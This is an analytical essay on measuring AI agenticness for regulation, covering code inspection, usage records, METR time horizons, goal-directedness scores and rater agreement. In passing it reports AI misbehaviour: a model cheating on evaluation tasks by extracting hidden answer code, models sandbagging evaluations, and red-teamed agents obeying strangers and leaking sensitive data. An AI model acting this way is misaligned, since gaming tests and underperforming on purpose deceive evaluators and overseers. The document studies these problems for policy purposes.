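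When systems are ranked by their average level, the ranking can depend on how the levels are numbered, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own examples show. Waymo's levels (4, 4, 4 and 2) average 3.5, and those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3, 3, 4 and 3) average 3.25. Renumbering the levels 0, 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7 instead of 0 to 5 keeps their order but makes the step from level 2 to level 3 the biggest. That is at least plausible for autonomy, where a human must be ready to take over at level 2 and the system does most tasks alone at level 3. Waymo's average becomes 5 and Claude's 5.25, so Claude is now the more agentic. If the law put heavier duties on the system with the higher average, renumbering the levels would change which company bore them.

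Taking the highest level avoids this problem because that level stays the highest after any renumbering that keeps the order. But this method still assumes that level 4 on one dimension is as serious as level 4 on another.

A lookup table is another way to combine levels without arithmetic. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use one for efficacy, with a cell for each combination of impact and environment, and a drafter can argue about each cell on its merits. But outside the row for systems that only observe, the cells follow a simple sum, with each step up in impact or environment adding exactly one level. The table therefore still relies on the assumption that the gaps are equal, since it treats the move from a simulated to a mediated environment as equal to the move from a mediated to a physical one.

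### The price of keeping a profile

A legislature could keep the agentic profile and attach different duties to different dimensions instead of combining the scores. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough for an agent at autonomy level A.1, while one at A.4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. They also suggest that assessors can test an agent with simple goals by comparing its output with its instructions, but may need to examine the internal reasoning of one with complex goals. Under such a scheme, version B would need close monitoring of its payments but only a simple test, which fits B better than any single tier.

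However, grading on four dimensions makes the law harder to follow. Each dimension has six levels. If each dimension has its own duties, a firm must look up the duties for four of 24 levels, and a regulator has 20 boundaries to defend instead of one. If the duties depend on combinations, for example because high autonomy matters more when efficacy is also high, there are 1,296 possible profiles. A customer or insurer could no longer ask which tier a product is in, and two lawyers could agree on all four scores and still disagree about what the firm must do.

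Raskolnikov (2019), in *Six Degrees of Graduation*, finds that existing legal sanctions vary along at least six dimensions, including culpability, effort to comply and the likelihood of detection, and that these are often "intertwined in obscure and perplexing ways". Drafters could limit the confusion by tying each duty to a single dimension. The firm could then work out B's approval duty from B's payment settings alone, without having to decide how complex B's goals are.

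## How can degrees of agenticness be measured?

A law that ties each duty to one dimension of agenticness needs a way to score every dimension it uses. Researchers have tried reading an agent's code, studying records of its use, giving it tasks of known length, comparing its choices with those of an ideal goal-seeker, and collecting what its maker has published about it. None of these methods scores agenticness as a whole, and most measure only one or two dimensions.

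### Reading the code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, score agents without running them, by reading their orchestration code, the part of the harness that passes the model's requests to tools, people and other agents. They grade an agent's impact (the consequences it could have) based on its actions and environment, and people's oversight of it based on the other three attributes in the table.

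| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Ready-made tools for specific actions | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Container that protects the host machine | Access to the internet and the host machine |
| Orchestration | Fixed order of steps | Flexible order, with a maximum number of exchanges | No maximum |
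| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user only about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

They tried the method on AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building agents, whose settings match the table fairly well. One setting controls when an agent waits for a person. Its three values, "always", "terminate" and "never", correspond to the three levels of human involvement. Another setting controls whether the agent's code runs inside a container, an isolated part of the computer.

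Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen and then agreed on consensus scores. Eight of the ten could run arbitrary code, seven had access to both the internet and the host machine, and seven never consulted the user. All ten kept at least some logs. Most developers kept AutoGen's default oversight settings, though one application, Composio, consistently overrode the default of running code inside a container. The maker of a framework can therefore affect the autonomy of other developers' products, and a rule that applied only to deployers would not address this.

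Some scores needed more judgment than the settings suggest. The applications Dream Team and GraphRAG each combine one sub-agent that involves a person with others that work alone. The published scoring rule places such a mixture in the middle level, but the consensus score was the highest level for Dream Team and the lowest for GraphRAG. The three researchers also agreed more often on some attributes than on others.

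The human-in-the-loop attribute works well for the invoice assistant. Version A always needs the clerk, B needs the clerk for some invoices, and C never does, so A would score lowest and C highest. The actions attribute works less well because it puts a tool that pays suppliers in the same category as a tool that searches the web. Both are ready-made tools for specific actions.

Cihon and colleagues leave out how specific the agent's goals are, because that depends on the model and on how people use the agent. Code inspection therefore covers directness of impact but not goal-directedness or underspecification. It also misses how people respond to the agent, such as a buyer who raises B's €500 limit or a clerk who has stopped reading the drafts.

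### Records of use

Usage records show how much independence people actually give an agent. Anthropic can follow whole sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, because it runs the product. It measured the length of each turn, which starts when Claude begins work and ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, about sixty times the median. The increase was smooth even when new models came out, so Anthropic doubts that better models fully explain it and suggests that experienced users were also coming to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious tasks.

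The figure has dropped a little since mid-January. Anthropic guesses this is because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people came back from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. If so, a company could cross a legal limit on turn length because its customers had changed, with no change to its product.

Turn length also depends on how fast the model generates text. One of Anthropic's models has a mode that generates text 2.5 times faster. If generating text took up all of a 45-minute turn, the faster mode would do the same work in 18 minutes, with equally little supervision. Turn length is a poor guide to what the agent does in that time, too. Version B might read and pay a €400 invoice in ten seconds, while a coding agent could spend 45 minutes editing files that nobody else will ever use.

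Approvals and interruptions are more direct evidence of human control. Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action in advance to watching and stepping in. But Claude Code asks new users to approve every action by default, so some of the early manual approvals may reflect that setting.

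The agent also limits its own autonomy. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. In a sample of 500,000 turns, the most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent has in practice, and that tests before release cannot fully measure it.

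Anthropic studies software that its customers build by having Claude judge from each tool call whether a person was involved. By this method, Anthropic finds some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. A regulator would have to get such figures for the invoice assistant from the firm, and they would not exist until customers started using it.

### Tests with tasks of known length

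METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR first has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take, though it estimates some of the times. It then has a model attempt each task several times, with tools but without help. Finally, it fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time that people needed. One way to write the curve is

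p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and k controls how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half whatever the value of k.

Suppose the curve that best fits a model's results has h = 120 minutes and k = 1. The model would then complete 89% of tasks that take a person 15 minutes, 67% of one-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is two hours, but its 80% horizon is only 30 minutes, so a law that used this measure would have to specify the success rate as well as the task length. METR also publishes an error range with each estimate.

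Anthropic cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a 50% success rate on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Newer models can complete longer tasks. When Anthropic made the comparison, the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, because METR's is based on how long a person would need and Anthropic's on how long Claude ran. METR's tests also take place in ideal conditions, where nobody interrupts the model and its actions have no real consequences. Still, Anthropic takes the two figures together as a sign that models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

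The time horizon is only a stand-in for the planning horizon, which is how far ahead a system's linked decisions reach. Version C's negotiation with one supplier might need an hour of a person's work, spread over six weeks. METR's method would treat it as a one-hour task, even though a concession in the first week limits what C can ask for in the sixth. Conversely, matching a thousand invoices to purchase orders could take a person a week, although no match depends on any other. METR also measures the time horizon of a model with a standard set of tools, so versions A, B and C would have the same time horizon if they shared a model.

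Other tests come closer to measuring planning. Lassiter and Bent include one that checks whether an agent still correctly uses information from an early step eight or more steps later. Another divides the fewest actions a task needs by the number the agent took, so an agent that takes ten actions on a task needing eight scores 0.8. These tests measure how well an agent plans, but a law that graded agents by planning horizon would require a measure of how far ahead they plan.

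Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation," which measures an agent's autonomy by the least human help it needs to pass a set of tasks. The assessor chooses a pass mark and first runs the agent with no user. If it passes, it is at L5, the level at which the user only observes. If it fails, the assessor repeats the tasks with a user who approves or rejects actions (L4), then with one who also gives advice (L3), and so on until the agent passes, which sets its level. An agent at L1 needs five rounds, though an assessor can save time by starting at the level that seems most likely.

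The procedure captures the interaction between user and agent, which code inspection misses. But like Shavit and colleagues' independent execution, it can give a worse product a lower score. With a pass mark of 90%, a version of C that got one payment in five wrong would fail the first round, and the assessor might place it at L4 or L3 even if its customers ran it without help. With a pass mark of 75%, the assessor could place the same software at L5.

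### Measuring the pursuit of a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a formal measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in describing a system as having goals when the description helps predict what the system does. The measure therefore compares two predictions of a system's behaviour, one that assumes a particular goal and one that assumes random choices.

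Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. The mouse sees the cheese and runs towards it 80% of the time. The calculation has four steps:

1. Write down the suspected goal as a utility function, here +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For every possible success rate, work out the most random behaviour that achieves it. With one decision, this gives a range of imaginary mice, from one that always finds the cheese to one that never does.
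3. Find the imaginary mouse that best predicts the real one. Here it is the mouse that runs towards the cheese 80% of the time.
4. Compare its predictions with a coin toss, using the average logarithm of the probability that each prediction gave to what the real mouse did.

For the best imaginary mouse, this average is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. For the coin toss it is ln 0.5, or −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always ran to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score 0.

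The measure has some useful properties. Multiplying the utility function by ten does not change the score, and a system cannot score above zero for a goal that its actions do not affect. However, a regulator might be surprised that a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. It gets this score because its behaviour is just as predictable from the goal, though MacDermott and colleagues note that a change of sign would make the score negative.

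The maximum also increases with the number of options and decisions, so ordinary software can score high. Suppose version A chooses the amount for a draft payment from 1,000 possible amounts and is right 99% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the others. For the goal of drafting the correct amount, it would score 6.78 out of a possible 6.91. A ranking by raw scores would put this fixed sequence of steps far above the mouse, and above almost any system that makes a single choice between a few options. Dividing each score by its maximum would still give A 98%. This result supports the assessor who argued that A is highly goal-directed, and shows that goal-directedness alone is a poor guide to what most people mean by an agent.

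When nobody knows the system's goal, as with a content recommender that might be trying to influence users' preferences in some unknown way, the assessor tests a class of possible goals and takes the highest score. Adding goals to the class can raise the score but never lower it, so a developer would want fewer goals tested than a regulator would. MacDermott and colleagues tested their algorithms only in small experiments, and somebody would have to model a commercial product's choices and their effects before applying the algorithms to it.

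*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tests language models directly and defines goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use the capabilities it has, because task performance alone reflects capability more than goal-directedness. Its four main tasks require a model to combine several abilities. Suppose separate tests of each ability suggest that one model could score 80 on such a task and another could score 40. If the first scores 60 and the second 40, the second is more goal-directed despite its lower score. The study found that most models were not fully goal-directed.

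A low score is not necessarily a fault. The same study notes that many ethical principles depend on partial goal-directedness, because the end does not justify every means. A model that fails a test rather than break its rules, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, might score lower for that reason. But a lazy model would also score lower, so the score would not distinguish the two.

An assessor also cannot assume that a model will show its goals in a test. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence as systems become more capable, because a system with a different objective may still benefit from looking helpful. It also cites research on models that underperform during evaluations. It therefore examines models' internal representations as well as their behaviour, and presents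 this as a first step. Under a law that increased duties with goal-directedness, a developer would face lighter duties if its model held back during the test.

### Scoring from public documents

The least intrusive method uses only what companies publish. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 67 systems available in 2024. It used Chan and colleagues' four dimensions, including underspecification, to decide which systems to include, but did not score the systems. To be included, a system had to be meaningfully more agentic than ChatGPT-4o, a version of OpenAI's chatbot. IBM's watsonx was among those that did not meet this requirement.

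Staufer and colleagues included watsonx in the newest edition, which covers products available at the end of 2025. They had also changed the criteria, so comparing the two editions does not show whether the product became more agentic. The new criteria turn several dimensions into yes-or-no questions. For goal complexity, an agent must reliably make at least three tool calls by itself and work from a high-level task without step-by-step instructions. For environmental interaction, it must be able to change things on a computer and choose its tools. The test for generality includes whether it can handle under-specified instructions.

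The researchers graded only autonomy on a range of levels. They chose 30 agents from 95 candidates and recorded 45 facts about each from websites, manuals, demonstrations and similar sources. Each expert covered one subject for all the agents, at least one other person reviewed every entry, and the companies had four weeks to correct mistakes. Only four companies' products drew substantive comments.

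The autonomy scores use Feng and colleagues' scale. Chat assistants that wait for the user after each set of actions were mostly at L1 to L3, and browser agents were at L4 or L5. Platforms on which businesses build their own agents were at L1 or L2 while someone designed the agent, but the finished agent often ran at L3 to L5, for example when an incoming email triggered it. One product can also cover most of the scale. ChatGPT is at L1 when it answers an ordinary question but can reach L4 when it takes actions on websites, and the user may not realise that a request has moved between levels.

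The researchers based these scores on what companies say about their products and did not test how the agents behave. They found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries, and for many business agents they could not tell whether customers can monitor individual runs. A regulator could demand the missing documents, but it would still be relying on descriptions by the companies whose duties depended on the scores, much as New York relies on employers to decide whether their hiring software falls under its law.

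### Which dimensions have no accepted measure

The table shows what each method can reveal about Chan and colleagues' four dimensions.

| Dimension | Code inspection | Usage records | Task tests | Goal-directedness measures | Public documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Not covered | Part of Anthropic's 1-to-10 autonomy score | Not separately | Not covered | Yes-or-no criterion |
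| Directness of impact | Approval settings, tools and environment | Automatic approvals, interruptions, human involvement | Assisted evaluation (a proposal) | Not covered | Autonomy levels L1 to L5 |
| Goal-directedness | Not covered | Not covered | Not separately | Formal score; use of known capabilities | Only through goal complexity |
| Planning horizon | At most, a cap on the number of exchanges | Turn length, as a weak sign | METR's time horizon, as a stand-in | Not covered | At least three tool calls, yes or no |

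Directness of impact has the most usable measures. Lassiter and Bent list a simple one, the share of tasks in which a supervisor has to step in, including by approving an action. If 20 of 100 invoices are above €500, the share is 100% for version A, 20% for B and 0% for C. The share depends partly on the customer. For a building company with 90 of 100 invoices above €500, it would be 90% for B.

Planning horizon can be measured only through proxies. Goal-directedness has formal definitions and experimental tests, but there is no established standard test for finished products. The most structured candidate in the compendium is an evaluation that grades five aspects of intentional behaviour, including purpose, foresight and persistence, from 0 to 4. For purpose, a system scores 0 if it only reacts and 3 if it keeps its goal despite distractions. The aspects are derived from American case law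 and philosophical writing about intent, which may make the evaluation easier for a court to understand.

Underspecification has no accepted measure, and the compendium does not treat it as a dimension. The word "underspecified" appears there in the top level of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of goal complexity, but it refers to a vague goal. Two existing scores come close to measuring underspecification. The first is for volition, another of the five aspects, and gives a 1 to a system that "fills small gaps only" and a 3 to one that independently launches multi-step plans. The second is Anthropic's autonomy score for individual actions, which is high when an agent decides for itself what to do and how, but also when no human is involved, so it mixes underspecification with directness.

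In the compendium, Lassiter and Bent also object that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade generality by how many tasks an agent has mastered but do not define mastery. They call for better tests of memory, which their own dimension of temporal coherence depends on. Some metrics appear under more than one dimension. For example, a score for choosing the right tool counts towards both environmental interaction and goal-directed behaviour, so a scheme that averaged the two would count the same result twice.

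An assessor could measure underspecification by giving a system the same ten-step task with all ten steps spelled out, then with five, then with only the goal, and recording how far its success rate fell. The result for version A would again depend on whether the assessor tested the product or the model inside it.

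## Are the measurements reliable enough for legal compliance?

Researchers can work with a rough score because they can publish its uncertainty and measure again later. A firm needs a more dependable score if it owes €200,000 on one side of a threshold and nothing on the other.

English drink-driving law depends on such a number. The limit is 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath. At the police station, officers take two samples on an approved device and use the lower reading, and they do not normally charge anyone who reads below 40. The five extra micrograms, about 14% of the limit, allow for error in the device. The test has the main qualities that a legal measurement needs:

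- **Construct validity** means that a measurement captures the property it is named after. A breath reading closely follows the alcohol in the blood, which is what impairs driving.
- **Repeatability** means that measuring the same thing twice gives nearly the same result. Technicians can check the device against a gas whose alcohol content they already know.
- **Inter-rater reliability** is how far independent assessors give the same score. Any officer would read the same figure from the printout.
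- **Advance knowledge** means that people can find out where they stand before they act. Drivers cannot predict their exact reading, but they can choose not to drink.
- **Contestability** means that people can challenge the result. The driver gets a copy of the printout and can call an expert to argue that the device was faulty.

Parliament also made construct validity easier to achieve by defining the offence as driving with more than the legal limit of alcohol in one's breath, so a court does not have to decide whether the driver was drunk. A legislature could do the same with AI by imposing duties on any model with a 50% time horizon above eight hours, without using the word "agent". But the other four requirements would still apply, and the time horizon would still have to correspond to something worth regulating.

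### An eight-hour line

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The best estimate is below an eight-hour (480-minute) threshold, but the interval includes values on both sides of it.

The chance of a wrong classification can be approximated in four steps.

1. Assume that the model's true horizon follows a bell curve around 320 minutes, measured in ratios (on a logarithmic scale) because task lengths range from seconds to days.
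2. The upper end of the interval, 729 minutes, is 2.28 times the estimate. In a 95% interval, that distance is 1.96 standard deviations.
3. The line is 1.5 times the estimate. Since ln 1.5 / ln 2.28 is 0.49, the line is 0.49 × 1.96, or about 0.97, standard deviations above the estimate.
4. About 17% of a bell curve lies more than 0.97 standard deviations above its centre.

A law would therefore have about a one-in-six chance of exempting a model it was meant to cover. This estimate uses the upper half of a lopsided confidence interval, and using the interval's average width instead gives 14%. Both figures simplify by treating the confidence interval as the range where the true value probably lies.

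By the same method, a regulator could be 95% sure that a model was below the line only if its estimate was under about 4 hours, and 95% sure that it was above only if the estimate was over about 13.6 hours. By comparison, the breath test needs a margin of only 14%. In METR's data, horizons double every 131 days if the trend starts in 2023 and every 89 days if it starts in 2024, so the best models would spend between five and eight months in the uncertain range.

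### Repeating the measurement

The interval mostly reflects which tasks METR chose. Someone who repeated the test with the same tasks might get a similar result, but this would not show that it was right. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, although the model had not changed. A three-hour threshold would have exempted GPT-5 under the old suite and covered it under the new one.

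The testing software has some effect too. METR ran five models on the same older tasks with two systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 122 minutes on the first and 164 on the second, while OpenAI's o3 scored 94 and 78. The differences were within METR's error ranges, and three models run on the new suite scored almost the same on both systems.

Human times are another source of error, because METR rates a model by how long people need for the tasks it can complete. Of the 31 tasks that should take a person at least eight hours, METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. METR (2026) later found that 80% of these estimates are probably within a factor of four of the true length. Even measured times depend on how they are averaged. If one person finishes a task in 4 hours and another in 16, the geometric mean, which METR uses, is 8 hours, while the ordinary average is 10.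 A statute with an eight-hour threshold would have to specify which average to use.

The March analysis also tested how much statistical choices affected the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the highest-scoring model. METR's standard method gave 11 hours and 59 minutes.

| Change to the method | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Assume success on every task under 15 minutes | About 9 h |
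| Adjust for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only the tasks that METR keeps private | 7 h 11 min |
| Use private tasks and adjust for noise | 5 h 20 min |

Three of the changes put the model below eight hours. A lawyer for Anthropic, which makes the model, could defend any of them as reasonable. But the analysis describes its noise adjustment as very uncertain, and it attributes the drop on private tasks mainly to a few public tasks that Opus 4.6 did very well on.

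In the second row, a model that did better on easy tasks would get a lower 50% horizon. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few unexpected failures there flatten the curve. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, and the suite has too few long tasks to correct this. Without those failures, the 80% horizon nearly doubles, to over two hours, even though the 50% horizon falls. If duties depended on the 50% horizon, a developer could sometimes lighten them by making its model more reliable on easy tasks.

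In early March, METR also corrected a modeling mistake that had inflated recent 50% horizons, and the fix cut them by up to 20%. If a legal threshold had been set at eight hours, the fix could have moved an AI model from 9.5 hours to 7.6 and ended the obligations that applied to it.

Despite these problems, the time horizon is still useful for research. In METR (2026), one of the measure's main authors discusses its limits and says the important result is the long-run rate of growth, not any one model's exact figure. Horizons have grown from seconds to hours, so an error of a factor of two barely affects the trend, but it is serious for a regulator classifying one product. The researcher wrote "I really have no idea" whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

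### When the model cheats

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness (METR, 2026). METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or uses methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR's estimate for the model depends on how it scores those attempts.

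| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. The middle interval extends to about five and a half years of full-time work. All three estimates are above eight hours, but if the legal threshold were 24 hours, the model's status would depend on how cheating was treated.

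METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, makes sense for learning which tasks a model can do properly. If it were used as a legal rule, a model that cheated more would score lower, and its developer would have lighter duties. Counting cheating as success would avoid that problem, but it would credit the model with tasks it never did. METR also saw signs that GPT-5.6 Sol was reasoning about the test environment, and a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently in use.

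Newer models are also close to the limit of the older suite. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. METR has since updated its tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, describes new tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. Open-ended tasks are more like real work but harder to score objectively. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) describes those capabilities as also "getting harder to measure".

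### A model's score and a product's duties

Even a precise time horizon measures the model rather than the product built on it. If versions A, B and C used the same model, an eight-hour threshold would cover all three or none, even though a clerk approves every payment in A and none in C.

The name "time horizon" also misleads people. A METR researcher stresses that it does not measure how long an AI can work independently, since models usually finish tasks much faster than a person would.

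The result also applies only to the kind of work tested, which in METR's case is mostly software and research. When METR applied the method to visual computer use, such as clicking through web pages, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with an eight-hour horizon on software might therefore have a horizon of only 5 to 12 minutes on this work. If version C negotiated by clicking through suppliers' websites, the software figure would greatly overstate what it could do.

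Software tests can also overstate performance on real software work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and 35% of its four-to-eight-hour tasks. Success also varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, so forecasts based on them greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. OpenAI's figures cover one company's work, but they are a reason not to assume that a product will match its benchmark horizon in real use.

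A buyer of invoice software would also care about success rates much higher than 50%. METR's researcher estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, more than the whole suite contains. The tasks would also need to be almost free of faults. If 2% were broken, every model would fail those tasks and get a measured 99% horizon of zero.

Lassiter and Bent observe that a leading agent leaderboard, which combines nine benchmarks, measures specific skills such as competitive programming, not the components of agenticness. They also report that agents often use shortcuts to raise their scores and that few evaluations detect this.

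### Would two assessors agree?

Schemes that sort products into levels rely on people's judgment, so regulators need to know how often two assessors would choose the same level. The percentage of matching answers is a poor guide, because assessors who guessed would sometimes match too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of products on which the two assessors agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

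Suppose two assessors each decide whether 20 products are agents.

| | Second assessor: agent | Second assessor: not an agent |
|---|---|---|
| First assessor: agent | 8 | 4 |
| First assessor: not an agent | 2 | 6 |

The two assessors agree on 14 of the 20 products, so their observed agreement (p_o) is 0.70. The first assessor labels 60% of the products "agents" and the second labels 50%, so they would agree on half of the products by chance (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50). Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. Six of the 20 firms would have different duties depending on which assessor they got.

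Kappa is especially useful when few products are agents. Suppose the assessors look at 100 products and agree that 90 are not agents and one is. Of the other nine, the first assessor alone calls five agents and the second alone calls four agents. They agree on 91% of products, but kappa is only about 0.13.

In a study by Cihon and colleagues, three researchers scored ten applications by reading their code. Their overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the kappa statistic for more than two assessors. By a common convention, values above 0.60 count as "substantial" agreement.

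| Attribute | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Orchestration (who decides the order of steps) | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | 0.65 |
| Environment | 0.60 |
| Observability | 0.47 |
| Actions | 0.30 |

Agreement was lowest for actions, although a regulator would probably want to know first what a system can do. The researchers could not always tell this from an application's main settings, because developers can add their own tools or use other frameworks. The consensus put eight of the ten applications at the highest level for actions, which makes chance agreement likely, so raw agreement may have been close to 80% even though kappa was 0.30.

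Raters agreed more about human involvement, but its definition was still unclear. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click, and they think the answer may depend on which actions need approval. The study was also a small pilot. Its raters had no stake in the result, so assessors hired by a firm and by its regulator would probably agree less often.

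Other attempts to classify agents provide less evidence about agreement. Staufer and colleagues had a second person review each entry in their index, but a reviewer who sees the first answer is not scoring independently. For the earlier edition, Casper and colleagues used a decision chart whose last step let them include systems at their discretion. They used that discretion only for systems that leading companies had announced but not yet released. A regulator with the same discretion would have to explain its choices to the firms it included.

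*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) judges its own agents to be at about L2 on a scale from L0 to L5, because they could carry out well-defined subtasks but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave, and the agents sometimes followed strangers' instructions or disclosed sensitive information.

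That level is hard to reconcile with their permissions. The agents had unrestricted access to a command line and could rewrite their own operating instructions, so they would score at the top of Cihon and colleagues' scale for actions. One agent disabled its own email program while trying to keep a secret. But the agents rarely used the features that let them work unprompted and usually asked people for detailed instructions, which may be partly due to faulty scheduling software. An assessment based on their code would therefore rate them as highly autonomous, while one based on records of their use would not.

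An older approach comes from robotics, where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems framework in 2005. According to Cihon and colleagues, the framework counts a system as fully autonomous when people expect it to complete a mission with set limits without anyone stepping in. Levels also depend on factors such as the complexity of the mission and the difficulty of the environment, so a level describes a system on a particular mission. Version B is fully autonomous if its mission is to pay known suppliers' invoices under €500, but not if its mission is to handle every invoice. Two assessors would have to agree on the mission before they could agree on the level.

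### Knowing the score in time, and challenging it

A firm has to plan its budget and launch date before anyone tests the finished product. It can plan around a code inspection because it already has the code and settings. Time horizons are harder to predict, even for specialists. In January 2026, when Opus 4.5 led with a 50% horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the highest at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, two and a half months after Opus 4.5 came out. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecasts already seemed much too conservative. She does not take the 12 hours literally, since its 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

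A developer that disputed its score could not examine most of the tasks, because METR keeps about 85% of them private. Publishing them would allow a proper challenge, but developers could then train their models on the answers. A regulator might let an independent expert see the tasks in confidence, much as courts do with trade secrets.

The current arrangements also give the tested company a say in what the evaluator publishes. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which drew on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but also that readers should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". In September, METR (2026) had ten working days of access to assess Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR said the work was not meant to verify compliance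 with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

The table compares the main methods against the five requirements.

| Method | Captures agenticness? | Repeatable? | Do assessors agree? | Known before launch? | Open to challenge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code inspection | Oversight and permissions, but not goals | Yes, while the code stays the same | Kappa from 0.30 to 0.67 | Yes | Yes, both sides can read the code |
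| Usage records | Control that people exercise in practice | Changes with customers | No agreement figure | No | Hard, because the seller holds the data |
| Time horizon | Length of task, for a model | Varies with tasks and statistics | Depends on rulings about cheating | Yes, but hard to predict | Hard, because most tasks are private |
| Assisted evaluation | Autonomy mixed with competence | Depends on the pass mark | Only a proposal so far | Yes, in principle | Depends on access to the tasks |
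| Goal-directedness scores | One dimension | Depends on which goals assessors test | No agreement figure | Yes, in principle | Yes, if assessors publish the goals |
| Public documents | What companies claim | Yes, until companies edit them | Review, but no independent scores | Often | Companies can send corrections |

The last method made it easiest for developers to object. Casper and colleagues sent them draft entries to correct, but only 36% replied. More would probably reply if a legal duty depended on the entry.

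### What the scores can support now

How reliable a measurement must be depends on what happens when it is wrong. For example, a firm with 40 AI products could score them by reading their code and send the ten highest-scoring to its security team. If one score is wrong, the team reviews a product unnecessarily or gets to a risky one later, but nobody outside the firm loses a right or pays a fine. The firm can also correct the score the same day without going to court.

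Wide error margins are also acceptable for disclosure if developers publish them. A law could require developers to report a model's time horizon with its error interval, the test version and how cheating was treated. A regulator would then see all three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is more informative than a statement that its time horizon is above or below eight hours. OpenAI thinks AI companies should have to track and publicly report signs that AI is speeding up the development of later AI. Developers would still have reason to choose flattering methods, so the law would need to set one method for everyone.

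An easy duty, such as notifying the regulator, could even apply when only the top of the interval crosses the threshold. With an eight-hour threshold, Opus 4.5's developer would have to notify the regulator because the model's interval reaches 12 hours. Some developers would send unnecessary notices, but each would take little effort.

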